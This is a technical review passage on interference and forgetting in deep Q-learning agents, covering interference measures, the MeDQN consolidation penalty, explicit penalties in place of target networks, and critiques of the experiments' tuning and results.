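Fedus and colleagues do not state the size of their replay buffer. Their Rainbow agent came from Dopamine, a research framework for reinforcement learning. Fedus also led a 2020 study of buffer size, and its code, Google Research's *experience replay*, sets the capacity to one million transitions by default. The Atari agents probably used the same size. If so, a buffer that large was not enough to remove interference.

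One reason is that an agent can store old transitions without training on them often. Rainbow uses prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more frequently. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained almost entirely on the opening at first because it had found nothing else. Later it trained on several score levels at once, then alternated between them. Fedus and colleagues point out that uniform sampling can also cause such shifts, because an agent that stays at the edge of what it knows fills the buffer with transitions from there.

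### Prediction errors in other parts of the game

To test interference more directly, Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments by score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, collecting the first key starts a new segment. They then trained a Rainbow agent on transitions from a single segment for 2,000 updates, the usual interval between refreshes of its target network, and measured the temporal-difference (TD) error in every segment. The TD error is the gap between an estimate and its bootstrap target. The target network stayed frozen, so the targets did not change and any rise in error came from changes in the network's own estimates.

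In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced the errors in the others. The same was true in Q*bert, except that training on later segments worsened the predictions for the opening. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments reduced the error there and increased it in all the others. Breakout also showed widespread interference, even though it has no separate rooms or stages. Training on its later segments interfered with the earlier ones more than training on the earlier segments interfered with the later ones.

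Pong and Q*bert were also games in which a fresh agent brought little or no benefit, so the results of the two tests are consistent. Together they are better evidence that interference contributes to plateaus than either is alone, although Fedus and colleagues describe the segment errors for only four games. The segment test is also harsher than normal training, where a batch usually contains several segments, so it shows how much damage training on one segment can do, but not how much occurs in an ordinary run.

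### A measure that works during training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a measure of interference that researchers could use while an agent learns. They illustrated the problem with two separate 20-by-20 grid rooms whose best routes run in opposite directions. The agent's input always identifies the room. When they trained DQN in the first room and then moved it to the second, its performance in the first room collapsed. A linear Q-learning agent with separate features for each room kept its performance.

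Their measure starts with the change in accuracy at one state-action pair:

accuracy change = (expected TD error after the update)² − (expected TD error before it)²

A positive number means that the update made this estimate worse. Averaging over many pairs gives the interference of one update:

update interference = max( average accuracy change, 0 )

Liu and colleagues average this over all the updates in an iteration, the period between two refreshes of the policy. For a whole run, they take the mean of the worst 10% of iterations, because a few very bad iterations can destabilise an agent yet barely change the overall average.

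The expected TD error is hard to calculate in a large environment, so in practice the squared TD errors of stored transitions replace it. Randomness in the rewards and next states inflates these squared errors, but with a target network it inflates them by the same amount before and after the update, so the difference between them is unaffected. To first order, the accuracy change is proportional to an inner product of gradients, as in the formula for the effect of one update. Here the gradients are those of the squared errors, so the sign of the inner product shows whether the update helps or harms accuracy.

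The choice of test transitions also matters. Liu and colleagues used a separate store of 1,000 transitions that approximates a uniform sample of everything the agent has experienced, so it can reveal damage to the value estimates for transitions that have left the replay buffer.

Averaging can hide forgetting, as the two-state example shows. Suppose the test set contains A and B equally often, and the agent trains only on B. The first update raises the squared error at A from 0 to 0.13 but lowers it at B from 36 to 29.2. The average error falls, so the interference is zero. It stays at zero for the first 13 updates, during which Q(A) falls from 10 to about 7.3, roughly three-quarters of its total fall. Interference becomes positive only when the error at B is so small that reducing it further can't offset the growing error at A.

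### Interference and unstable performance

To test whether the measure is related to performance, Liu and colleagues used Deep Q-iteration, a version of DQN that keeps the data-collecting policy fixed during each iteration. This removes one source of change, but it means they did not test standard DQN here. They ran it on CartPole and on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Buffers held 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 transitions, iterations lasted 100, 200 or 400 steps, and the network's two hidden layers had between 64 and 512 units each. Ten runs per combination gave 360 agents with target networks and 360 without.

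They compared interference with degradation, which is the gap between an agent's best performance so far and its performance after the latest iteration. For each run, they again took the mean of the worst 10%. They found that interference correlated strongly with degradation among agents with target networks, though they give no coefficient. Agents without target networks were so unstable that the comparison meant little, since many had hardly learned anything to lose.

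Wider networks tended to have more interference and more degradation, and target networks reduced both. The architectures differed only in width, so the correlation between interference and degradation may not hold for other kinds of network. It also doesn't show that interference caused the drops in performance. Liu and colleagues say they did not carefully control for exploration or for the data in the buffer. They also trained agents on stored data, then let them continue learning in the environment. Interference and degradation were again correlated, although a few agents had far more interference than the rest.

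An earlier study, *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (Liu, White and colleagues, 2020), is more directly relevant to small buffers. It defined interference as a fall in the return that the agent's policy would actually earn, and tested DQN with buffers of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 transitions on CartPole and a two-room task. Buffer size had little effect on interference or performance. This is not surprising in the two-room task, because the agent spent 70,000 steps in the second room before returning to the first. Even the largest buffer had lost every transition from the first room long before then.

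The refresh rate of the target network mattered much more in the 2020 study, but its effect differed between tasks. Target networks reduced interference in the two-room task but increased it on CartPole. The 2023 study found that they reduced it on both CartPole and Acrobot. The two studies used different measures and slightly different algorithms, and either difference could explain the conflict.

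The 2020 study also measured where in the network interference arises. On CartPole, the mean of the worst 10% of interference values was 18.2 for updates to the last layer and 5.1 for updates to the layers before it. Training the hidden layers to produce sparse outputs, so that fewer units were active for each input, reduced the last layer's figure to 5.1. Much of the interference therefore seems to come from output weights that many states share, as all positions did in Zhang and Sutton's grid-world network.

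### Online-aware training

Liu and colleagues also used their definition to design what they call online-aware algorithms, which reduce interference. These train the network toward weights that will still give a low error over the buffer after several more updates, whereas ordinary training minimizes only the current error.

The version that worked best uses Reptile, a method from meta-learning, which trains networks so that they learn well later. At each step, the agent copies its weights θ and makes n ordinary updates to the copy, using random batches from the buffer. It then moves its original weights part of the way towards the result, θₙ:

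θ ← θ + α(θₙ − θ)

Liu and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 updates to the copy, and values of α from 0.03 to 1. Earlier work had shown that Reptile approximately increases the inner product between the loss gradients of different batches, which makes an update that reduces the error on one batch more likely to reduce it on the others.

The experiment compared online-aware training with standard Deep Q-iteration and with two variants, one using batches 10 to 40 times larger and the other maximising the inner product directly. All agents had buffers of 10,000 transitions, and each result is an average over 30 runs. Without target networks, online-aware training greatly reduced interference and degradation and improved returns on both tasks. Neither variant reduced interference nearly as much, and in two cases larger batches increased it.

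With target networks, the gain was clear on CartPole but slight on Acrobot, where the agent was already learning reasonably well. Larger batches did better than online-aware training on Acrobot, but worse than standard training on CartPole.

The larger batches help control for the amount of data, because an online-aware agent processes several batches per step. However, no comparison agent made several successive updates per step, so those extra updates could explain some of the gain. The researchers also tried 48 combinations of settings for online-aware training but only 12 for the standard agent. The extra tuning can't explain the whole gain, since the variant that maximised the inner product had 60 combinations and did worse without target networks.

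### Forgetting as a lack of self-consistency

In their study of buffer sizes, Sanati and colleagues call a learner self-consistent if training on its own predictions leaves those predictions unchanged on average, and they count any drift as forgetting. This measure does not depend on errors or scores.

A coin gives a simple example. Suppose that a learner starts with every possible bias equally likely, sees two heads, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It now gives the next flip a 3/4 chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 4/5 and a tail would lower it to 3/5. By the learner's own estimate, these outcomes have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so the average of its possible new predictions is

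3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4

The prediction changes after every flip, but its average stays the same. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learners always have this property, so a learner can change its beliefs without forgetting anything. Training a neural network by gradient descent does not guarantee this property.

Their propensity to forget measures the size of the drift:

Γₖ = D(q, qₖ*)

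Here q is the learner's current prediction, qₖ* is the average prediction of many copies after k updates on simulated data, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The main experiments used 1,000 copies.

The measure can miss some losses because it uses an average. Suppose a learner estimates the chance of heads by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. Old flips gradually lose nearly all their influence. But if the estimate is p and the simulated flips come up heads with probability p, the expected new estimate is also p, so the learner does not forget when judged by its prediction for the next flip.

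### Forgetting in DQN on CartPole

Sanati and colleagues ran DQN on CartPole with ten random seeds and a buffer of 10,000 transitions. The TD loss was low early in training, rose as the agent took in new information, and then fell as its values settled. The propensity to forget also started low, rose, and then fell.

Sanati and colleagues take this as a sign that forgetting helps the agent learn, but the pattern also has a simpler explanation. A gradient step is proportional to the error, so larger errors produce larger weight changes, which tend to alter more of the network's predictions. Forgetting and TD loss could therefore rise and fall together even if forgetting didn't help the agent learn.

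To apply the measure to DQN, Sanati and colleagues converted the action values in each state into probabilities with a softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the values. If the values of all the actions fall by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the measure registers no forgetting. If two actions have values of 10 and 9.9 and then swap values, the agent's preferred action changes, but the probability of the action it used to prefer only falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. The measure is therefore a weak indicator of whether the agent will act differently. Lan and colleagues checked this more directly on Mountain Car by tracking the preferred action during training.

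Sanati and colleagues also report that some forgetting can be better than none, but they found this in regression, not in DQN. They trained a small network to fit a noisy sine curve from 40 data points, varying its size and its momentum, a setting that makes each update continue partly in the direction of earlier ones. Training was most efficient at a moderate level of forgetting. In the DQN experiments with different buffer sizes, by contrast, performance was best where forgetting was lowest. But low forgetting did not ensure learning. When the target network changed very slowly, the agent's predictions were stable but it failed to learn.

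### Telling loss from useful revision

The restart experiments compare scores, not individual values, so they cannot distinguish the loss of a correct value from the correction of a wrong one. Measures based on TD error can tell them apart when the target is right. If an update for B corrects an overestimate at A, the change at A counts as an improvement in both the segment test and the 2023 measure. Measuring only churn, which some later methods penalise, would not make this distinction.

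Changes in TD error can mislead because most targets depend on the network's own estimates. In the earlier example, the damage to Q(A) also made the bootstrap target for state C too low. An update that moves Q(C) from its correct value towards that target reduces the TD error, so it counts as an improvement even though it makes Q(C) less accurate. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to know whether an update interferes with the agent's own objective.

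The self-consistency test is meant to exclude useful revision, since a learner has nothing to revise when the data matches its existing predictions. This works for a classifier, which can generate its own labels, but less well for DQN, because the copies learned from the real environment and may have been responding to new evidence.

The 2020 measure avoids the problem of wrong targets by running the policy in a simulator before and after an update and comparing the actual returns. It can therefore show whether the update made the agent's behaviour worse. However, it needs many simulated episodes to be accurate, and it cannot detect damage to values that doesn't change which actions the agent chooses.

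## MeDQN: holding new values close to the target network

In the two-state example, replaying A's transition restored Q(A) after training on B had lowered it. But the network already had the right value for A before it trained on B. An agent that kept a copy of the network from that time could train towards the copy's value for A without storing A's transition.

Lan and colleagues' 2023 method, MeDQN (memory-efficient DQN), penalises the network when its action values move away from those of the target network, which DQN already keeps for computing bootstrap targets.

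### Learning a sine wave in two halves

Lan and colleagues first demonstrated the idea on a regression problem, with no rewards and no moving targets. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units had to fit the curve y = sin(πx) for x between 0 and 2. It trained for 1,000 updates on inputs from 0 to 1 only, then for another 1,000 on inputs from 1 to 2 only. After the first stage, the network fitted the first half of the curve almost perfectly. After the second, it fitted the second half well but no longer fitted the first.

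The paper describes this as a mismatch of objectives. The experimenters want a low error on the whole curve, but the loss in stage two covers only the second half. Gradient descent minimises that loss successfully even if it ruins the fit to the first half.

They then repeated the experiment with a copy of the network, θ⁻, saved at the end of stage one. The loss in stage two became

average of (f(x; θ) − y)² for x from 1 to 2, plus average of (f(x̂; θ) − f(x̂; θ⁻))² for x̂ from 0 to 1

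Here f is the network's output, and x̂ is drawn at random from the range of inputs in stage one. The network now learned the second half without forgetting the first, although the experimenters had stored none of the original training samples.

The sine wave is a favourable case, because the experimenters copied the network when it was accurate and never replaced the copy. The protected inputs also didn't overlap with the new training inputs, so the penalty never interfered with new learning. A Q-learning agent, by contrast, copies its network at fixed intervals, whether or not the values are right, and often has to revise values for the same states it is trying to protect.

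### Losing the best action in Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. Lan and colleagues picked one state at random (position −0.70, velocity 0.042) and recorded which of the three actions the network rated highest in that state during 100,000 training steps.

With a buffer of 10,000 transitions, DQN found the best action and mostly kept it, but with only 32 it repeatedly lost and relearned it. MeDQN, also with a buffer of 32, consistently preferred the best action. The researchers checked this over many runs but show only one, and don't report how often the preferred action changed in the others.

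This is more direct evidence of forgetting than a falling score, because the agent first chose the right action and later chose a wrong one. However, the two best actions may have had nearly equal values, since the car loses one point per step and a single wrong action may delay it by only a step or two. If the car is 60 steps from the goal and γ is 0.99, the correct value is about −45.3, and a delay of one step lowers it to −45.8. An error of about 1% could therefore change which action the agent chooses. The trace fits small, repeated interference at least as well as catastrophic forgetting.

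### The consolidation loss

MeDQN compares the current network with the target network at a sample of states:

L_consolidation = average over sampled states s of Σ ( Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ⁻) )²

The sum runs over all the actions a. Lan and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the actions the agent takes most often, but treating all actions equally worked better in a preliminary experiment. The full training loss is

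L = L_DQN + λ × L_consolidation

L_DQN is DQN's usual loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The consolidation loss is a functional regulariser, so the weights can move far as long as the outputs at the sampled states stay close to their old values. In the two-state example, the weights that are right for both states, (10, −7.5), are 7.5 from the starting weights, while training on B alone reaches weights that are 6 away. Yet a penalty on changes in Q(A) is zero at (10, −7.5), because Q(A) is still 10 there.

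Just after the agent refreshes the target network, the Q-network and the target network are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore has no effect on the first update and begins to pull the values back only once they have moved.

How strongly a given λ weights the penalty depends on whether L_DQN sums or averages the squared errors in a batch. The 2023 paper sums them, while *Toward Efficient Reinforcement Learning Under Non-Stationarity* (Lan, 2025), a doctoral thesis that restates the method, averages them. With batches of 32, the same λ gives the penalty 32 times as much weight relative to L_DQN in the thesis version. The calculations below use one trained state at a time, so the sum and the average are equal.

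### What the penalty does in the two-state example

In the original example, Q(A) is correct at 10, Q(B) is 6 but should be 0, and the agent visits only B. Without a penalty, the updates that lower Q(B) to 0 also lower Q(A) to 6.4.

Suppose the agent now penalises changes at A with a weight of 4. The first update still lowers Q(A) by 0.36, since the penalty starts at zero. With the same step size as before, Q(A) drops to about 9.35 after four or five updates and then recovers. With enough training, the weights reach (10, −7.5), where Q(A) is 10, Q(B) is 0 and both parts of the loss are zero. But if the agent refreshes its target network when Q(A) is 9.35, the penalty will pull Q(A) towards 9.35 from then on.

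The agent doesn't know that A's value is right and B's is wrong, so it may also penalise changes at B. With a weight of 4, its loss at B is

Q(B)² + 4 × (Q(B) − 6)²

This is lowest when Q(B) is 4 × 6 / 5 = 4.8, so Q(B) can't fall below 4.8 until the next copy, however long the agent trains. After that copy, the penalty holds Q(B) close to 4.8 instead of 6, and the minimum moves to Q(B) = 3.84. Each copy allows Q(B) to fall to 0.8 times its previous value, so it takes 19 copies for Q(B) to fall below 0.1. The penalty slows learning at B but doesn't change the value Q(B) eventually reaches.

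Bootstrapping makes the delay longer for earlier states. The bootstrap target of a state that leads to B stays too high for as long as Q(B) does. If the agent also penalises changes at the earlier state, that state's value will lag behind its already delayed target.

If the agent penalises changes only at B and never samples A, Q(B) falls by the same factor of 0.8 per copy, and each point it falls still lowers Q(A) by 0.6. By the first copy, Q(A) has dropped to 9.28. After many copies it reaches 6.4, the same value it would reach without any penalty, so the penalty only slows the loss at A. In a real network, A may get some protection if the agent samples states that resemble it, but not if every sampled state comes from a different part of the game.

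The penalty also preserves mistakes. If A's correct value were 5, a penalty at A would stop the updates at B from improving Q(A). Lan and colleagues note that an update would ideally change only the values of the states in the training batch, which is why they draw a separate sample of states for the penalty. That sample can still include states whose values need to change.

### A penalty that grows during training

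At a trained state, a penalty of weight λ limits the change in value to a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the full correction before each copy to the target network. This fraction is 99% when λ is 0.01, 33% when it is 2, 20% when it is 4 and 11% when it is 8.

Lan and colleagues tested these four weights, as well as 0.1, on Mountain Car. They kept each weight fixed throughout training, chose the best learning rate for it and averaged the results over 20 runs. With weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the agent learned fast at first, but then learning became slow and unstable and performance dropped. With larger weights, the agent learned more slowly at the start but more steadily later, and it reached higher scores.

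An untrained network has little worth preserving, so MeDQN starts with a weak penalty and strengthens it during training. When λ rose linearly from 0.01 to 4, the agent learned quickly at first and kept a high score to the end. All later experiments also started λ at 0.01, with a final value between 1 and 4 chosen separately for each task.

The runs with a fixed weight of 0.01 also show roughly what happens on Mountain Car without the penalty, since 0.01 is close to zero. The buffer held 32 transitions throughout. The agent did well before it got worse, so forgetting is a more plausible explanation than it would be for an agent that never learned. Overfitting is another possibility, because the agent made four updates in a row on the same 32 transitions. A penalty on changes elsewhere would limit the damage from overfitting too.

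Raising λ on a fixed schedule requires the experimenter to know in advance how long training will last, and the penalty grows whether or not the agent has learned anything. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may reach new rooms only late in training, and it would then have to learn their values when the penalty is near its strongest.

### Random states or real ones

The penalty should weight each state by how often the agent visits it. The distribution of visits usually cannot be computed, so Lan and colleagues proposed two approximations.

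MeDQN(U) uses made-up states. For each number that describes a state, the agent remembers the lowest and highest values it has seen. In Mountain Car this means storing four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. To make up a state, the agent draws each component uniformly between its two bounds. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent updates the bounds with its current state.
2. It takes an action and stores the transition in a buffer that holds a single batch of 32.
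3. Every few steps, it makes one or more updates using all the transitions in the buffer. For each update it draws a new batch of random states and computes the penalty on them.
4. At fixed intervals, it copies its weights to the target network.

MeDQN(R) computes the penalty on a batch of real states drawn from an ordinary recency buffer. It draws a separate batch of transitions from the same buffer for the DQN loss. The buffer has to be much larger than one batch, though in the experiments it was a tenth the size of DQN's.

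Keeping new values close to the target network's at made-up states can protect the values at real ones. The paper explains this with a linear model that has n weights. If the old and new versions of the model give the same outputs at n random inputs, then with high probability all their weights are the same, so they agree everywhere, even if none of those inputs is a state that could occur.

But a model whose weights can't change can't learn either, so Lan points out in the thesis that the aim is to keep the consolidation loss small, not to make it zero. Once some change is allowed, it matters which inputs the penalty covers. The two-state example shows that the penalty can even increase the error. The bounds there are 0.6 to 1 for the first feature and 0 to 0.8 for the second. If the agent penalises the average squared change over that whole range and trains until its loss stops falling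 before each copy, Q(A) rises by about 0.68 for every point that Q(B) falls, and it ends at about 14.1. The error is then 4.1, compared with 3.6 without any penalty.

This happens because the penalty limits the average change across the range, and A lies at one corner of it. A network with thousands of weights has many more ways to fit B without disturbing other states, so the result is weak evidence of how often using random states fails in practice. Still, a low penalty on random states does not guarantee that the value of any particular real state will change little.

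Lan and colleagues also give a mathematical bound. Let d(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, and D(s) the squared difference between the two networks there, added up over the actions. If there are N possible states, then

Σ d(s) D(s) ≤ Σ D(s) = N × (average of D(s) over all states)

The inequality holds because no share d(s) exceeds 1. The left-hand side is the penalty on the states the agent visits, and the average on the right is the penalty on uniformly random states. If the penalty on random states is zero, the penalty on visited states must also be zero.

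The factor N makes this a weak guarantee when there are many states. With a million states, an average difference of 0.001 only ensures that the penalty on visited states is at most 1,000. A game screen made of 1,000 on-off cells has 2^1000 possible states, nearly all of which never appear in the game. The paper notes that random states don't cover the visited ones well in such cases and proposes MeDQN(R) as the remedy.

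Random states can also fail when each state consists of only a few numbers. *Endpoint Replay* retested a version of MeDQN(U) in 2026 on the Pinball task, where the state is just a ball's position and velocity. It performed poorly, probably because many of the random combinations of position and velocity were impossible.

### Matching DQN with 32 transitions

Lan and colleagues compared MeDQN(U) with DQN on four tasks whose states consist of two to seven numbers: Mountain Car, Acrobot, Catcher (where a paddle catches falling fruit), and Pixelcopter (where the agent steers a helicopter past obstacles). DQN had a buffer of 10,000 transitions and MeDQN(U) had 32. A second baseline, DQN(S), was DQN with a buffer of 32.

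MeDQN(U) did better than DQN on all four tasks, with results averaged over 20 runs on Mountain Car and Acrobot and 10 on the other two. DQN(S) was less stable than DQN and scored lower. In a separate test on Mountain Car, DQN's performance got steadily worse as its buffer shrank.

Poor settings alone probably don't explain the weak results of DQN(S). In their 2025 work on activation functions, Lan and colleagues ran DQN on the same four tasks with six buffer sizes from 32 to 10,000, and tuned it thoroughly. With ordinary activation functions, its performance still dropped significantly as the buffer shrank.

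### Games with larger inputs

The 2023 paper then tested the methods on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid with a separate layer of cells for each kind of object. DQN had a buffer of 100,000 transitions, MeDQN(R) had 10,000, and MeDQN(U) and DQN(S) had 32 each. Each result is an average over ten runs.

In Asterix and Breakout, where a state has 400 numbers, both versions of MeDQN matched or beat DQN. In Space Invaders, with 600 numbers per state, and Seaquest, with 1,000, MeDQN(R) was comparable to DQN, while MeDQN(U) scored significantly lower than MeDQN(R). DQN(S) did much worse than the others in every game.

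Lan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions mainly to the states each one sampled. But MeDQN(R) also had a buffer about 300 times as large, and it refreshed its target network every 1,000 steps instead of every 300. Either difference could account for part of the gap. Running MeDQN(U) with a buffer of 10,000 transitions would have separated the effect of the random states from that of the buffer.

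The success of MeDQN(U) in Asterix and Breakout is harder to explain. MinAtar's cells are either on or off, but uniform sampling gives them fractional values, so practically none of the sampled states could appear in the game. Penalizing changes on these states may still protect the values of real states, because the network uses the same weights for both. Or the penalty may just keep the network from changing too much between target network updates.

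Finally, the researchers tested MeDQN(R) on five full Atari games that others had picked as representative of the whole set. They gave MeDQN(R) a buffer of 100,000 transitions and compared it with DQN using buffers of 100,000 and 1,000,000. Each agent played 50 million frames with five random seeds. By median score, MeDQN(R) clearly beat DQN with the larger buffer in Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, and matched it in Battlezone and Double Dunk.

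Total memory use fell from 8.9 GB to 3.1 GB with MeDQN(R) and a buffer a tenth the size. The saving was less than tenfold because the rest of the program also needs memory. DQN with the smaller buffer used 2.9 GB, so the penalty added only about 0.2 GB. MeDQN(R) also trained faster, at 280 to 350 steps per second compared with 230 to 270 for DQN. Each of its updates takes more computation, but it made only half or a quarter as many updates.

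### Uneven tuning

MeDQN has more settings than DQN, and Lan and colleagues tuned them. On the four small tasks, they tried five learning rates for each agent. For MeDQN(U), they also chose among three final penalty weights, three numbers of updates per batch and four intervals between rounds of updates, which gives up to 180 combinations, compared with five for each baseline. On MinAtar, there were 80 combinations for MeDQN and five for each baseline. On Atari, they chose among four combinations for MeDQN(R) and ran DQN with the default settings of a standard software library.

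DQN had some tuning, because its settings on the small tasks came from an earlier paper. DQN(S) is the weaker baseline. The paper describes buffer size as the only difference between the two, but its list of settings shows that on Mountain Car DQN updated every eight steps and DQN(S) updated at every step.

Update frequency is especially important when the buffer holds a single batch. DQN(S) updated at every step, so it used each transition about 32 times in quick succession before discarding it. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, MeDQN(U) did best with one update every 32 steps, which uses each transition once. Its learning rates in those games were 33 and 100 times those of DQN(S). The poor scores of DQN(S) there may therefore come partly from overfitting to 32 very similar transitions, and a version that also updated every 32 steps would have been a fairer comparison. Repeated use of transitions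 can't fully explain the results on Mountain Car, where MeDQN(U) used each one about 128 times.

The cleanest comparison is on Acrobot, where the settings chosen for DQN(S) and MeDQN(U) differ only in the penalty. Both use the same learning rate, buffer size, update interval and target-network interval, with one update per batch. MeDQN(U) did better, and uneven tuning of the other settings can't explain the difference, though this is only one task.

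Tuning can also make a method look better than it is when researchers report the same runs they used to choose its settings, because the best result among many combinations is partly due to luck. Lan avoided this on Atari by rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds. MeDQN(R) still beat DQN in the same three games and matched it in the other two. The new seeds don't correct for the lack of tuning for DQN, which updated every ten steps, while MeDQN(R) could update every 20 or 40.

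### Seaquest with and without the penalty

In the best-controlled test of the penalty, an ablation on the MinAtar version of Seaquest, Lan and colleagues removed only the penalty from MeDQN(R). They tuned the number and frequency of updates for the ablated version too. The table shows average final returns over ten runs, with one standard error, alongside those of plain DQN.

| Transitions in buffer | MeDQN(R) | MeDQN(R) without penalty | Plain DQN |
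|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25.82 ± 1.69 | 20.10 ± 0.71 | 20.48 ± 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 27.92 ± 1.53 | 19.78 ± 1.19 | 21.38 ± 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 17.22 ± 0.90 | 16.04 ± 0.60 | 15.04 ± 0.66 |

The penalty raised the score by 28% with a buffer of 100,000 transitions and by 41% with 10,000, and both gains are large compared with the standard errors. Without the penalty, the method scored about the same as plain DQN at every buffer size, so the extra tuning of its updates doesn't explain the gains.

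With 1,000 transitions, the penalty raised the score by only 7%, which could easily be chance. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the penalty makes up for a small buffer by preventing forgetting. If a smaller buffer causes more forgetting, the penalty should help most when the buffer is smallest. The paper describes MeDQN(R) as more robust to buffer size than DQN. MeDQN(R) scored higher at all three sizes, but it lost 38% of its score when the buffer shrank from 10,000 to 1,000 transitions, while DQN lost 30%.

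On Seaquest, plain DQN also did about as well with a buffer of 10,000 transitions as with its usual 100,000. The penalty improved the agent's score, but the smaller buffer worked without it too.

Forgetting is still a reasonable explanation. The restart experiments on Atari suggested that agents suffer from interference even with large buffers, so a penalty could help them too. MeDQN(R) also draws the states it protects from the buffer, so with a buffer of 1,000 transitions it can only protect states from the last 1,000 steps. Older states are unprotected, like A when the agent penalises changes only at B. On this account, the penalty does prevent forgetting, but it protects the fewest states when the buffer is small, which is when forgetting is worst.

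Another explanation doesn't involve forgetting. The penalty spreads each correction over several copies of the target network, as it did for Q(B), so a single unusual batch has less influence. It may also slow the growth of overestimated values. These effects could help an agent with a large buffer even if it had forgotten nothing. They might not be enough for an agent whose 1,000 transitions cover too little of the game.

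The scores fit both explanations. One way to separate them would be to train on the latest 1,000 transitions but draw the penalty's states from the latest 10,000. If the penalty works by protecting old values, this should recover much of the missing gain. If it works by smoothing the updates, the older states should make less difference. This would save little memory, since states take up most of a buffer, but it would show whether MeDQN(R) fails at 1,000 transitions because the buffer no longer holds the states whose values need protecting.

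## Other penalties on changes to outputs and to weights

Lan and colleagues designed MeDQN to work with a small replay buffer. Other researchers have tried similar penalties on output changes with ordinary large buffers, mainly to make training more stable, and their agents improved too. A large buffer already keeps old experience in the training data, so such penalties may not work by preventing forgetting. Other methods limit changes to the network's weights instead of its outputs, and one of these has worked with almost no buffer.

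### A penalty in place of the target network

DQN uses its target network to compute bootstrap targets, and MeDQN also uses it as an anchor for the new values. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Target Networks*, kept only the anchor. Their loss for one transition is

½ ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) )² + (κ/2) ( Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ⁻) )²

The target now comes from the current weights θ, so it is never out of date, though the gradient step still treats it as a constant. The older copy θ⁻ appears only in the penalty, and κ sets the penalty's strength.

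Unlike MeDQN's penalty, this one applies to the state and action the agent is training on, so it does not specifically protect other states. In the two-state example, it would not stop Q(A) from falling to 6.4.

In a revised version of the work, Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, show that an ordinary target network also contains a hidden penalty. DQN changes Q(s, a) in proportion to an error that uses the old copy's value for the next state. Adding and subtracting the current network's value for that state splits the error into two parts:

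[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] − γ [ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) ]

The left-hand bracket is the error Q-learning would use without a target network. The right-hand bracket is how far the next state's value has moved since the weights were last copied to the target network. The explicit penalty replaces that last term with κ [ Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ⁻) ].

The strength of the hidden penalty is the discount factor γ, which is part of the task, so researchers can't tune it separately. The penalty also measures the change in value at s′ but makes the correction at s. If the value of s′ has risen since the target network was last copied, the correction lowers the value of s. This lowers the value of s′ only if the gradients at the two states have a positive inner product. If the inner product is negative, lowering the value of s raises the value of s′ further.

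### When a target network causes divergence

Piché and colleagues prove that, with linear value functions and a fixed policy, a target network can make learning diverge when it would otherwise converge. This can happen with a single weight w, as in the following example. State D has the value w and leads to state E, which has the value −2w. There are no rewards, so both correct values are 0. The discount factor is 0.9, w starts at 1, and the agent trains only on the transition from D to E.

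With a target network, D's target is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and w settles at that value if the agent trains for long enough before the next copy. E's value is then 3.6, so the next target is 3.24, and the one after that is −5.83. The error grows by a factor of 1.8 with every copy.

Without a target network, the target rises from −1.8 as w falls from 1, and they meet at the correct value of 0. With the explicit penalty and κ = 1, w falls to 0.26 before the first copy and shrinks by the same factor before each later copy.

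Piché and colleagues also prove that learning that converges without a target network still converges with the explicit penalty if κ is small enough and the copies are far enough apart. When learning diverges without the penalty, adding it may not help. If E's value were 2w instead of −2w, learning in the example would diverge whether it used a target network, the penalty at κ = 1, or neither. The proofs don't cover deep networks or the changing policy of a Q-learning agent.

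### Results in a small maze and on Atari

Piché and colleagues compared the two methods in Four Rooms, an 11 by 11 grid divided by walls with narrow gaps. The grid is small enough to compute the true action values, which all lie between 0 and 1. The two methods did about equally well when the agent mostly followed its own policy, but the agent with a target network did much worse when at least half of its actions were random.

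When half the actions were random, refreshing the target network every 10 updates left some estimates outside the possible range in a typical run. Infrequent refreshes kept the estimates stable but made learning very slow. The explicit penalty allowed a better compromise because the researchers could set its strength and the refresh interval independently.

They then replaced the target network with the penalty in standard Atari agents. They chose κ using two random seeds and tested it on ten new ones, leaving most other settings at a software library's defaults. The table shows the average scores for DQN with κ = 0.75.

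| Game | Target network | Explicit penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,266 | 7,939 | +9% |
| Breakout | 320 | 339 | +6% |
| Enduro | 463 | 576 | +24% |
| Q*bert | 7,321 | 10,118 | +38% |
| Seaquest | 2,392 | 3,387 | +42% |
| Space Invaders | 1,375 | 1,495 | +9% |

The benefit was less consistent for stronger agents. Double DQN reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. The penalty improved its scores in four of the six games but lowered its Seaquest score from 10,638 to 7,124. With Rainbow, the penalty improved scores in two games, made little difference in three and lowered the score in Breakout. Rainbow's largest gain, from 9,907 to 17,127 in Space Invaders, is uncertain because both averages have standard errors above 3,000.

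### CHAIN: penalising the side effects of the last update

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, set out to reduce churn directly. They define value churn as the average change in the network's values over a reference batch, which the agent draws separately from the training batch:

value churn = average of | Q(s, a; θ′) − Q(s, a; θ) | over the reference batch

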